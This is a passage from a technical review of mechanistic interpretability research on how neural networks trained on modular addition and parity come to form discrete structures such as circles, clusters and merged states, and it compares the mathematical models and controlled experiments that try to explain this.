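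Zhong and colleagues also tested whether only the midpoint matters. If it does, a small change to a's embedding should have the same effect as an equal change to b's. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other. When the researchers varied how much learned attention a network kept, it switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm over a narrow range, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

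Circles were also less common than earlier papers had suggested. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. However, the criterion was strict, requiring each of the four main directions of variation to be almost a pure wave. A network with two circles of equal strength can fail it because the circles can mix in those directions.

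### Disputes over how many algorithms there are

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward units, just after attention, in Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks. In a clock, attention has already added the angles by this point, so the pairs should lie on a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza method. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within each frequency.

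Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. They assume that each unit receives one cosine wave over a and one over b. The pairs then form a disc if the phases of the two waves always match, and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, if the phases are independent. A torus keeps the two angles separate. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. Neither matching nor independent phases allow a clock. This is good evidence against the idea that attention completes the addition, but a shared disc does not by itself explain why the two networks' final outputs had such different patterns.

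Earlier in 2025, an overlapping team had proposed a common description at a higher level in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular sum into smaller ones. For example, a number modulo 12 is completely identified by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum of 9 and 5 has remainder 2 in both cases, so it equals 2 modulo 12. Waves can split a sum in the same way. On a 12-hour clock, a wave with four cycles repeats every three hours, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 3.

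A prime modulus has no such smaller remainders, but an approximate version still works. With 66 numbers, a wave of 11 cycles repeats exactly every six numbers, so all multiples of 6 get the same value. With 67 numbers, each step of 6 shifts the wave by 1/67 of a cycle, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 get slightly different values. A ReLU unit that is active for one of these numbers is usually active for those a step of 6 away too. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers an approximate coset. Each unit narrows the answer down to one such run, and units with other frequencies narrow it further.

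McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for p = 113 to have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times larger. The trained networks' frequency counts followed a logarithmic curve closely, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, like Gromov's, which use every available frequency. Adding a layer or an embedding sharply reduces the number, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

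McCracken and colleagues also found that, with 66 numbers, every type of network they trained tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that give approximate cosets, so the team gave up its first hypothesis that networks use the exact theorem. The approximate version is a broad template, which they say both clock and pizza circuits can carry out. It unifies the earlier results partly by leaving out the details on which those results differ.

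### Square waves in ReLU networks

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and no separate embedding, using p = 97 and weight decay. The training set was 30% of the 9,409 pairs, and each experiment used 15 random starts. In most hidden units, the input weights were close to a square wave, which is high for half of each cycle and low for the other half, with intermediate values only near the switches between the two levels.

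Swaroop measured how strongly a single frequency dominated each unit's weights. The units fell into two groups, scoring above 7.5 and below 5, while random weights score 2 to 3. Silencing the lower group changed the accuracy by only 0.0004. In the upper group, the two sets of input weights and the output weights always had the same main frequency. The phases also satisfied Gromov's rule, φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, with a correlation of 0.9986.

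These weights are only approximately binary. On average, 68% of a unit's input weights were within 10% of its typical high or low level, compared with 100% for a perfect square wave and about 30% for a perfect cosine. A square wave also contains a component at three times its main frequency, with a third of the main component's strength. This component was stronger in the ReLU networks than in networks with other activation functions, but even in the widest ReLU network it had only 22% of the main component's strength. Near-binary weights are compatible with the good cosine fits that McCracken and colleagues reported, because a cosine captures 81% of the variance of even a perfect square wave.

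Suppose a ReLU unit's input weights form ideal square waves with values +1 and −1. Its total input is 2 if a and b both fall in the high halves of their waves, and otherwise 0 or −2, so the unit is active only when both do. If the high half for a is centred at 40 degrees and the one for b at 100 degrees, the angle of the sum is most likely to be near 140 degrees when the unit is active, so the output weights should peak there, consistent with the phase rule. A single unit gives only a rough indication of the answer, but hundreds of units with different frequencies and phases can identify it.

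Swaroop also built untrained networks from ideal waves to compare the shapes. With 64 ReLU units, a design with square input waves and cosine output waves reached 44% accuracy, while one with cosines throughout reached 37%. With 64 units that squared their input, the square-wave design reached 80% and the cosine design 96%. Both designs were nearly perfect with 512 units. Trained networks showed the same pattern. Square waves appeared with ReLU but not with squaring or with three smoother functions (GELU, SiLU and tanh). Swaroop suggests that training favours whichever shape gives higher accuracy, but the comparison does not test that explanation directly. Square waves also appeared at other moduli and in every network with at least 96 hidden units.

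### Recovering the sum from networks that fail

Swaroop's most striking result comes from networks trained with wrong labels. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the finished networks answered only 0.40% of the unseen pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing (about 1%). Swaroop then read the main frequency and the three phases from each unit and replaced all its weights with ideal waves of equal strength, with no biases. With square input waves and cosine output waves, the rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The procedure also worked on "saturation checkpoints", copies of the network saved when it first reached 99% accuracy on the training set. Average accuracy on unseen pairs was as follows:

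| When Swaroop read the weights | Wrong labels | Trained network | Square inputs, cosine outputs | Cosines throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of training | None | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| End of training | 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| End of training | 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Saturation | None | 0.00% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Saturation | 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 61.4% |

As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights and got an accuracy of about 1/97, the same as guessing. The frequencies and phases therefore contain information from training, and do so well before the network generalises. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

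That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In a smaller set of three runs without wrong labels, no ReLU unit at saturation passed the threshold for a clear wave, and the three main frequencies matched in only 16% of units. The rebuilt network works because the analyst supplies the shape of the waves, gives every unit equal strength and removes everything else. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy at saturation fell from 85% to 55%. At that stage the weights hold faint traces of the right phases, but the network itself cannot yet use them. Gromov likewise saw no apparent periodic structure in networks that had just fitted their training data, although a measure of periodicity had been rising slowly since the start of training.

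The rebuilt networks also behave differently from the originals because they correct most of the originals' mistakes, as Omlin and Giles's smallest automata did. Although they are good evidence of what a network has partly learned, they predict its outputs poorly.

Tanh networks were an exception. They reached 99.6% accuracy, but the rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. Their phases followed the usual rule in some units and were half a cycle off in others. Swaroop left this for future work, but the rebuilt versions probably failed because their biases had been removed. Reversing the sign of tanh's input reverses the sign of its output. Shifting both input waves by half a cycle reverses the input but leaves the angle of the sum unchanged, so without a bias the part of the output that depends on a + b must be zero. With a bias, that part can be positive or negative, which would account for the two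 groups of phases. The low score is therefore weak evidence that tanh networks add in a different way.

### When the loop appears

Analysts use Fourier analysis to look for waves they already expect. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) instead used persistent homology, which detects loops in a set of points without assuming a frequency or an order. The method joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. A loop appears when points around a ring join up, and it fills in at a larger distance, when links form across the middle. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two distances. Loops that arise by chance usually have very low persistence.

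They applied the method to the embeddings of two-layer transformers and of networks without attention, for p = 113, 149 and 197, with five random starts for each setting. In the transformers with p = 197, the largest persistence stayed at about 0.08 while the network memorised its training pairs, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalised. Networks trained on fewer pairs generalised and formed loops later. In the networks without attention, the largest persistence rose from 0.08 to about 0.3 in the embeddings, and to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the third hidden layer.

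To check that long training alone does not produce loops, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more shuffled, they failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and the loop signal disappeared. The loop therefore accompanies generalisation, but it appears later than the signs that Nanda and colleagues and Swaroop measured. Analysts could see those signs before the test accuracy rose, but only if they already knew what kind of wave to look for.

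### Separate points or a continuous circle

It is unclear whether a circle with p marked points counts as discrete structure. Only p numbers enter the network, and adding 1 always moves a point by the same angle, so "addition modulo p" can describe the outputs exactly on those inputs. But the method is continuous. If an error moved the 5 in the earlier example by 10 degrees, the sum would also be 10 degrees off, and the identities would not move it back to the nearest number. The answer would still be 2, because the network rounds at the end by choosing the candidate with the highest score. In a recurrent network with well-separated clusters, by contrast, the update itself can shrink small errors.

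The clock and pizza methods also differ in whether they merge states. In a clock, all pairs with the same answer arrive at the same point on the circle, so the p² pairs are reduced to p points. In a pizza, the pairs (9, 5) and (8, 6) lie on the same line but at different distances from the centre. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that networks really learn the disc, then the pairs have not merged at that layer, although swapping a and b already makes no difference.

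The number of frequencies also affects how the embeddings are arranged. On a single circle, every number has two close neighbours. When all three frequencies for p = 7 have equal strength, each wrong answer gets the same total score of −0.5, and the seven embeddings are equally far apart in six dimensions, so their distances no longer reflect the order of the numbers around a circle. Classifiers often move towards such an equidistant arrangement late in training, a tendency known as neural collapse, which would need p − 1 dimensions here. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that modular addition contradicts this prediction because networks learn a two-dimensional circle instead, but that is true only of each frequency separately. The five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network together take up ten of the 112 possible dimensions, and a network like Gromov's, which uses every frequency,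 should come much closer to the equidistant arrangement.

Swaroop's square waves look more literally discrete, since an ideal one gives each hidden unit only one bit about each number, namely which half of the cycle it is in. But the networks trained on correct labels do not depend on this discreteness, since replacing their near-binary weights with smooth cosines of the same frequency and phase leaves accuracy at 99.96%.

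## Mathematical models of why representations merge and become evenly spaced

Several research teams have proposed mathematical models of how training produces clusters, even spacing and circles, even though an ordinary loss does not directly reward these structures. Each model simplifies the network enough that its training can be solved mathematically, and most of the teams then compared the solution with real training runs.

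### Even spacing from equal sums

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues began with ordinary (non-modular) addition. Their toy network learns a vector E_i for each number i, adds the vectors for the two numbers being added, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small feed-forward network that produces the answer.

Liu and colleagues assume an ideal decoder, which fits every training example and never gives the same output for two different inputs. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both in the training set, this decoder must output 5 for both E_1 + E_4 and E_2 + E_3, so the two vector sums must be equal. The four points are then the corners of a parallelogram, possibly a flattened one. In general, E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n whenever i + j = m + n and both pairs are in the training set.

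For the numbers 0 to 3, there are only three such equations:

- E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1
- E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, from 0 + 3 = 1 + 2
- E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2, from 1 + 3 = 2 + 2

The first equation rearranges to E_2 − E_1 = E_1 − E_0, so the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 1 to 2. Likewise, the third makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 2 to 3. All three steps are therefore equal, and the numbers form a one-dimensional point lattice. Any two of the equations are enough, because they imply the other one. The second equation alone makes only the first and last steps equal, so unevenly spaced positions such as 0, 1, 5 and 6 also satisfy it.

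Even spacing lets the network answer sums it has never seen. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, which give the first two equations, and also 2 + 2. The third equation then follows, so the decoder receives the same vector for 1 + 3 as for 2 + 2 and answers correctly. For the numbers 0 to 5, eight well-chosen sums out of the 21 possible are enough to determine the spacing completely.

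To describe how the vectors move during training, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with a simpler "effective loss":

ℓ = (average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²) / (sum of |E_k|²)

The average covers all pairs of training examples with equal sums. The denominator keeps the total squared size of the vectors constant, so gradient descent can't lower the loss by shrinking them all to zero. For example, if the representations of the numbers 0 to 3 start at −3, −2, 2 and 3, the three equations are off by 3, 0 and −3. The average squared error is then 6, and the loss is 6/26, or 0.23. Gradient descent moves the middle two representations closer together and the outer two farther apart, until all four are evenly spaced at about −3.42, −1.14, 1.14 and 3.42.

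Liu and colleagues motivate the formula by analysing a linear decoder that changes much more slowly than the vectors during training. In that case, two examples with the same answer attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between them. The formula omits the decoder's other effects.

### How much data the spacing needs

The model predicts a critical amount of training data. Along each dimension, the equations still hold if all the numbers' positions shift together or the gaps between them stretch by the same factor, so at least two free choices always remain. If there is a third, the training set does not force the numbers to be evenly spaced. Liu and colleagues calculated how often random training sets leave only two free choices when the task is adding pairs of numbers from 0 to 9, which gives 55 different problems, ignoring order. The probability rose sharply when the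 training set contained about 40% of the problems, or 22 of them. In trained networks, the time needed to form 95% of the possible parallelograms also changed sharply at about 40%.

Above this point, the predicted time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ_3, where λ_3 is the rate at which the slowest error in the spacing shrinks. If a third free choice remains, λ_3 is zero and the spacing never becomes even. More data generally makes λ_3 larger, which fits Power and colleagues' observation that grokking happens sooner with more training data. The predicted times matched the trend in real networks but not the exact step counts.

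Real decoders also fall short of the ideal one. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sums that imply all three equations for the numbers 0 to 3, but the networks sometimes satisfied only some of the equations. Making the decoder learn ten times faster than the vectors gave less even spacing than making it learn ten times more slowly.

### Learning rates and weight decay

This competition between decoder and vectors led Liu and colleagues to map the outcomes of training under many settings. They trained on 45 of the 55 sums and sorted each run into one of four phases:

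| Phase | Steps to 90% training accuracy | Steps to 90% accuracy on unseen sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | Under 100,000 | Less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Under 100,000 | At least 1,000 steps later, but under 100,000 |
| Memorisation | Under 100,000 | Not within 100,000 |
| Confusion | Not within 100,000 | Not within 100,000 |

When the decoder learned fast and the vectors learned slowly, the network memorised, because the decoder fitted the training sums before the vectors had moved into place. With a very slow decoder and fast vectors, the network took a long time to generalise. Comprehension required vectors that learned somewhat faster than the decoder. Strong weight decay on a fast decoder led to confusion. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, so Liu and colleagues regard it as a symptom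 of badly chosen settings.

Smaller starting distances between the vectors helped generalisation, while small batches of training examples, which make the gradient noisier, delayed it. Weight decay on the vectors made little difference. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, moderate weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation considerably, as did dropout, which switches off random units during training. With enough dropout, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the grokking delay disappeared.

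The effective loss does not explain why the transformer's number vectors formed a circle when it generalised. In modular addition, the equations would again make every step equal. Because p equal steps lead back to the starting point, each step would have to be zero, so no set of distinct points satisfies all the equations. For the complete addition table with an odd modulus, every arrangement centred on zero has the same effective loss. With three remainders, for instance, the two sides of the three equations differ by 3E_0, 3E_1 and 3E_2, apart from signs, and the loss is always 3.

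To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues suggest measuring distance by the decoder's response. Two sums in the same "pizza slice" would then count as close even if they are far apart in space. Their equations do not include such a decoder, so the model explains even spacing on a line better than it explains circles.

### Merging from shared futures

Recurrent networks need a different model, because each hidden state must support many later outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe base theirs on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. In the parity task, the strings 01 and 10 need the same output, both immediately and after any further input added to both. Suppose the network already gives the right output for 01 but not for 10. If training moves the hidden state for 10 towards the state for 01, the output for 10 also moves towards the right answer. Sometimes this is the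 fastest way to reduce the loss.

The mathematical model treats the two hidden states as vectors that can move freely. For each of the N continuations that follow both histories in the training data, a separate smooth function turns the hidden state into an output. The states start close together, so each function is nearly linear between them. Gradient descent adjusts the states and the functions at the same time. Van Rossem and Saxe solved the resulting equations exactly, and the final distance D satisfies

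D² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + RT), with A = D_0² − RS.

Here D_0 is the starting distance. S is the average squared difference between the two states' outputs at the start, divided by D_0². T is the average squared difference between the outputs they should have. R is N multiplied by the learning speed of the hidden states relative to that of the output functions. The states merge only if T is zero and A is negative. With invented values of D_0² = 0.04 and S = 0.01, the formula gives:

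| R | T | A | Final D² | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | The states merge |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | They move closer but stay separate |
| 10 | 1 | −0.06 | 3.13 | They move far apart |

A large R favours merging because the hidden states then move faster than the output functions. More continuations increase R because every continuation contributes to the gradient on the hidden states, but only one contributes to the gradient on each output function.

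The initial size of the weights affects merging through D_0 and S. If each step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between states by a factor G, which is less than 1, then two states with the same required outputs merge roughly when C < N × G^(n−m), where m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant. Since n can be zero, the condition usually depends on N × G^(−m). For m = 8, G^(−m) is 256 if G = 0.5 but only 2.3 if G = 0.9. Smaller initial weights, longer histories and more data therefore make merging more likely.

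But longer histories also have fewer continuations. When training strings have up to 10 symbols, a history of length m has 2^(11−m) − 1 continuations, counting the empty one, so N roughly halves with each extra symbol. According to the formula, longer histories therefore merge more easily only if G is below about one half. Because C is unknown, we cannot use the formula to predict exactly which settings will produce merging.

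### Memorise first, merge later

Van Rossem and Saxe tested these predictions on their parity network, which generalised to strings of length 10,000. The network had 100 ReLU units, started with weights a tenth of a standard size, and was trained without weight decay or other regularisation.

All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output. About half of randomly chosen pairs would have disagreed, so the merging clearly depended on the task. As predicted, merging began only above a certain history length. Many pairs that could have merged did not, particularly those with short histories, so the extracted automaton had redundant states. Some pairs with longer histories also stayed separate, possibly because they never came close enough for the mathematical model to apply.

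The next experiment varied the number of training strings and the initial weight size. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped sharply from chance to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The same boundary separated networks with many states from networks with few, which is the strongest support for the model. Randomly generated tasks that needed up to seven states gave similar results.

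The first version of the model does not explain why the network builds a separate state for every history before merging them. A second version addresses this by letting the two hidden states move at different speeds. A longer history passes through the same recurrent weights more often, so a small change in those weights usually moves its hidden state further. The distance between the two states can therefore grow before it shrinks. In the trained network, pairs whose histories differed more in length were more likely to separate early. The average distance between all the states never fell during training, so the states did not merge just because the whole hidden space shrank.

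Merrill and Tsilivis considered weight decay and the saturation that growing weights might cause as possible explanations for merging. In these experiments, states merged without weight decay and in networks with ReLU units, which have no upper limit at which to saturate. Either factor could still contribute in other networks.

Transformers fit the account less well. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and counted distinct states during training. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, as the number of states did in the recurrent network, but the hidden states showed no clear merging. Modular addition gave the same results. The counts depended heavily on the distance threshold for treating two states as the same. A much larger or smaller threshold gave either a single state or the maximum number at every checkpoint, so the attention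 result is suggestive at best. Even if attention patterns do merge, a transformer has no recurrent update that would turn them into the transitions of a finite automaton.

### Why each unit learns one frequency

Another kind of model leaves out the course of training and describes only the best final network. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to modular addition. The margin on one example is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, and the network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. Larger weights inflate all the scores, so networks must be compared at the same total weight size. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, as a penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible margin for its weight size.

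Morwani and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, as in Gromov's construction. They proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) units and the complete addition table as training data, each unit in any network with the largest margin uses a single frequency in its input and output weights, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

The first property follows because the useful part of a unit's contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one from the weights on a, one from the weights on b and one from the output weights. If a unit puts all its strength into one frequency, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its strength equally between two frequencies, each of the three strengths falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35. The total is then 0.71, which is 29% less than with a single frequency.

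Using several frequencies across the network also widens the margin. In the earlier example with p = 7, one frequency at full strength separates the right answer from the best wrong answer by 0.38. Three frequencies, each at a third of the strength, together separate them by 3.5/3, or 1.17. This comparison measures weight size as the theorem does, by adding up the cubes of the units' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares.

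To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 71. When the units squared their inputs and training included a small weight penalty of the kind the theorem assumes, the margin approached the predicted maximum and each unit's weights formed a wave of a single frequency. A ReLU network trained with an ordinary squared penalty on its weights learned similar waves, although the theorem does not cover that case.

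The prediction that every frequency appears fits Gromov's networks but not the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used only five. McCracken and colleagues found that the average margin rises as a network with a learned embedding acquires more frequencies. This is consistent with the theory, so something else must stop such networks from learning every frequency. The proof also assumes the complete table of sums, so it cannot explain how networks generalise to unseen pairs or why grokking is delayed.

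The same method can produce two-valued weights. One example is a network that computes the parity of k chosen bits out of n, with units that raise their input to the kth power. To reach the largest margin, each unit must give the k relevant bits weights of equal size, which can differ only in sign.

### A simplex or a circle

Merging is simpler in an ordinary classifier, where inputs with the same label need the same output and there are no later inputs to consider. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that the last-layer hidden states of each class shrink towards their average late in training. In this pattern, called neural collapse, the class averages also become equidistant, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. The averages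 of three classes form an equilateral triangle, those of four form a regular tetrahedron, and those of C classes form a regular simplex with C − 1 dimensions. The output weights line up with the class averages.

Liu and colleagues applied a version of their effective loss to images of handwritten digits, with an attraction between images that share a label. This loss reproduced the collapse within classes but did not arrange the class averages in a simplex. They conjecture that the simplex would also require some repulsion between classes.

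*Beyond Neural Collapse* uses a calculation to explain why training on modular addition might produce a circle rather than a simplex. It compares K unit-length output-weight vectors arranged on a circle with K arranged as a simplex. The total loss for each arrangement is its cross-entropy, which is lower when the right answers get higher scores, plus a penalty multiplied by a strength coefficient.

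The penalty is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in each independent direction. This penalty arises when the output weights are the product of two matrices and weight decay shrinks both. The argument fails with a single matrix, because weight decay would then penalize both arrangements equally, as each consists of K vectors of length 1.

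For K = 97, the circle's cross-entropy is 0.236 higher, but its penalty is 13.9 instead of 96.5. The circle has the lower total loss when the penalty strength exceeds about 0.0029. For larger K, the cross-entropy difference stays nearly constant while the penalty difference grows roughly in proportion to K, so this threshold falls roughly as 1/K.

Networks can also use several circles, however, and for K = 97 all 48 frequencies at equal strength form the simplex. The same formulas give approximate costs for these cases, here with a penalty strength of 0.003:

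| Frequencies | Dimensions | Extra cross-entropy | Sum of singular values | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (circle) | 2 | 0.24 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 19.7 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 31.1 | 0.14 |
| 48 (simplex) | 96 | 0 | 96.5 | 0.29 |

Just above the published threshold, a single circle is better than the simplex but worse than two or five circles. It is better than two circles only when the penalty strength exceeds about 0.02. Allowing several circles fits the small sets of frequencies in real transformers better than the paper's choice between one circle and a simplex. The threshold between a circle and a simplex also depends on the size of the network's scores, rising from about 0.003 to 0.03 when they are ten times larger.

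*Beyond Neural Collapse* also proposes that the output weights can settle into a plane early, because each training example sends a gradient to all of them. In this account, gradients pass through the output weights to reach the number vectors, so they then act only within a matching plane. Weight decay removes the parts of the vectors outside that plane, and the addition task arranges the numbers at equal angles.

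The proofs assume a prime modulus, balanced classes, hidden states that already line up with the output weights, and output weights that initially lie in a plane. The paper's own evidence from training is a plot of circles in a network for addition modulo 97. The paper does not measure the proposed order of events and relies on earlier studies for it.

### When clusters become possible

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, models the timing of cluster formation. The method fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to a network's hidden states without affecting its training. All the clusters have the same precision β, which is 1 divided by their variance in any direction. Their centres start at the average of the hidden states. As long as the clusters are broad, the centres stay together. They can separate once β exceeds

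β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the hidden states in any direction).

If that variance is 4, for example, the critical precision is 0.25. Near this point, the separation ε between the centres follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise.

The first term makes a small separation grow once β exceeds β_c, and the second, with α positive, limits the growth. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation because one stable state splits into two. The separation starts very small, so it can take a long time to become visible after the centres become unstable.

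Yang tested the idea on one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. In all 15 runs of the main experiment, β passed β_c within 60 steps. With p = 97 and weight decay of 1.0, it did so at about step 37, but the network generalised only at about step 8,900. When the network generalised, the spread of hidden states within each answer, relative to the spread between answers, fell by a factor of more than 10,000. Van Rossem and Saxe found no merging in a similar transformer, but their count used a fixed distance, so they could have missed a relative change like this.

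Weaker weight decay lengthened the delay, to about 38,000 steps at 0.3 and 147,000 at 0.1. Without weight decay, β still passed β_c, but none of the three networks generalised within 50,000 steps. Yang takes this as evidence that the network needs weight decay to leave the plateau. The runs were too short to establish that, since networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 would not have generalised in 50,000 steps either. Gromov's networks did grok without weight decay.

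The crossing is a poor predictor of when clusters will appear, because it happened at almost the same time in networks that generalised early, late or not at all. Weight decay explained most of the variation in timing, but Yang found that relationship by fitting a curve to the results, not by deriving it from the bifurcation equation.

### Agreements and omissions

In the first two models, training pulls together any two internal vectors that should produce the same outputs. In a recurrent network these vectors are hidden states, so they merge. In the addition network they are sums of number vectors, and because each number appears in many sums, the number vectors become evenly spaced. Neural collapse is the case in which the vectors share a class label. Margin maximisation and the comparison of circles with simplexes instead concern which arrangement separates the answers well with the smallest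 weights.

The models differ in what their equations leave out:

| Model | Noise | Regularisation | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Absent | Absent from the effective loss | The equations omit the decoder |
| Van Rossem and Saxe | Absent | Absent | Appears only as different learning speeds |
| Morwani and colleagues | Absent | Essential, but vanishingly weak | One hidden layer |
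| *Beyond Neural Collapse* | Absent | Essential, above a threshold | Two multiplied weight matrices |
| Yang | A random term | No separate term for weight decay | Absent, since the model uses only the hidden states |

These omissions matter most for weight decay. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network merged states without it, so discrete structure does not always require it. In modular addition, weight decay may instead favor an arrangement with smaller weights and reduce the training time needed to reach it. The evidence on initial scale is more consistent, since smaller starting values helped in both the addition network and the parity network. More training data also helped in both, although Liu and colleagues' threshold depends on which equations the data contain, while van Rossem and Saxe's depends on how many continuations two histories share.

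The role of noise is unresolved. Small, noisy batches delayed generalisation in Liu and colleagues' addition network, whereas in Yang's equation noise creates the small initial separation that grows into clusters. Noise also matters after training, because a merged state is useful over long inputs only if the update does not amplify small errors. A loss can target this property directly. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) showed this with a tiny tanh network for binary addition, whose hidden states settled into separate regions, each of which the update maps into its own interior.

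## Experiments that change one training condition at a time

Controlled experiments more directly test what mathematical models can only suggest about the causes of discrete structure. Researchers train networks that differ in one condition and compare their hidden states. If adding the condition produces the structure, the condition is sufficient, at least in combination with everything else the networks share. If the structure never appears without the condition, the condition is necessary. One experiment can establish sufficiency in its own setting, but necessity is a broader claim that a single counterexample from any other network would refute.

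### The activation function

Most activation functions, the nonlinear functions in a network's layers, act on each number separately, so they treat the axes of the hidden space, one per unit, differently from other directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether this is enough to organise hidden states around the axes. The experiment compared two versions of tanh:

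elementwise: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)

rotation-symmetric: f(x) = tanh(|x|) · x/|x|

Here |x| is the length of the vector x. The two functions agree on the axes, where both turn (3, 0) into (0.995, 0), but differ elsewhere. Elementwise tanh turns (3, 1) into (0.995, 0.762), which changes the vector's angle from the first axis from 18 to 37 degrees. The rotation-symmetric version gives (0.945, 0.315), which shortens the vector but keeps its angle at 18 degrees.

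Bird trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on small colour photographs. A classifier would have been less suitable because its output units, one per class, already single out certain directions. The main comparison used five networks for each activation function, all with a hidden layer of 18 units. Bird also examined a layer that comes before any activation function, where tanh could not have created clusters just by squashing values towards −1 and 1.

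Bird plotted the 18-dimensional hidden states by taking the plane through each pair of axes, projecting onto it the hidden states within about 41 degrees of it, and overlaying all 153 planes. With elementwise tanh, the hidden states formed narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them, and the beams sharpened during training. With rotation-symmetric tanh, they formed a broad, smooth cloud. The number of projected points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the elementwise networks and stayed near 2,000 in the rotation-symmetric ones. Part of the increase comes from counting the same hidden state more than once, since a hidden state on an axis appears in all 17 planes that contain that axis.

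Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Like tanh, it acts on each number separately, but the two functions have little else in common. Again, only the elementwise version produced beams, not the rotation-symmetric one. In the first hidden layer, however, the beams usually lay in two opposite directions along a single diagonal. Bird's tentative explanation is that Leaky-ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all 18 numbers are positive, one of 262,144 possible combinations of signs, and that training stretches the hidden states across the edge of this small region. When Bird modified Leaky-ReLU to treat positive and negative numbers alike, as tanh does, the beams often moved to the axes.

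An elementwise activation function was therefore enough to produce these beams, even though reconstructing photographs does not require them. Clustering does not always require such a function, since some deeper networks with rotation-symmetric tanh formed clusters at other angles. The evidence is visual, with no numerical measure of how discrete the hidden states are. Bird found that even random data can produce faint spots on the axes in such plots, but these were much weaker than the beams.

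Directions aligned with units don't necessarily reflect the task. One check is to retrain the network with a different activation function. Swaroop's square waves depended on ReLU, so they would fail this check. The underlying single-frequency waves are more robust.

The beams are discrete only in direction. Hidden states lie at different distances along each beam, so replacing a beam with one symbol would lose information.

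Bird suspects that the beams lose information that the smooth cloud keeps, and reports preliminary results on reconstruction error. When Bird standardised the photographs, rotation-symmetric tanh had the lower error at every width and depth. Without standardisation the results were closer, and in one network with 32 units elementwise tanh did best. On handwritten digits, rotation-symmetric tanh had the lower error in all but one comparison, and in every comparison with Leaky-ReLU. These results link discretised representations to higher error, but they do not show that the beams cause it, because rotation-symmetric tanh preserves the direction of every vector, which could make reconstruction easier whether or not beams form.

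### Discrete answers from continuous inputs

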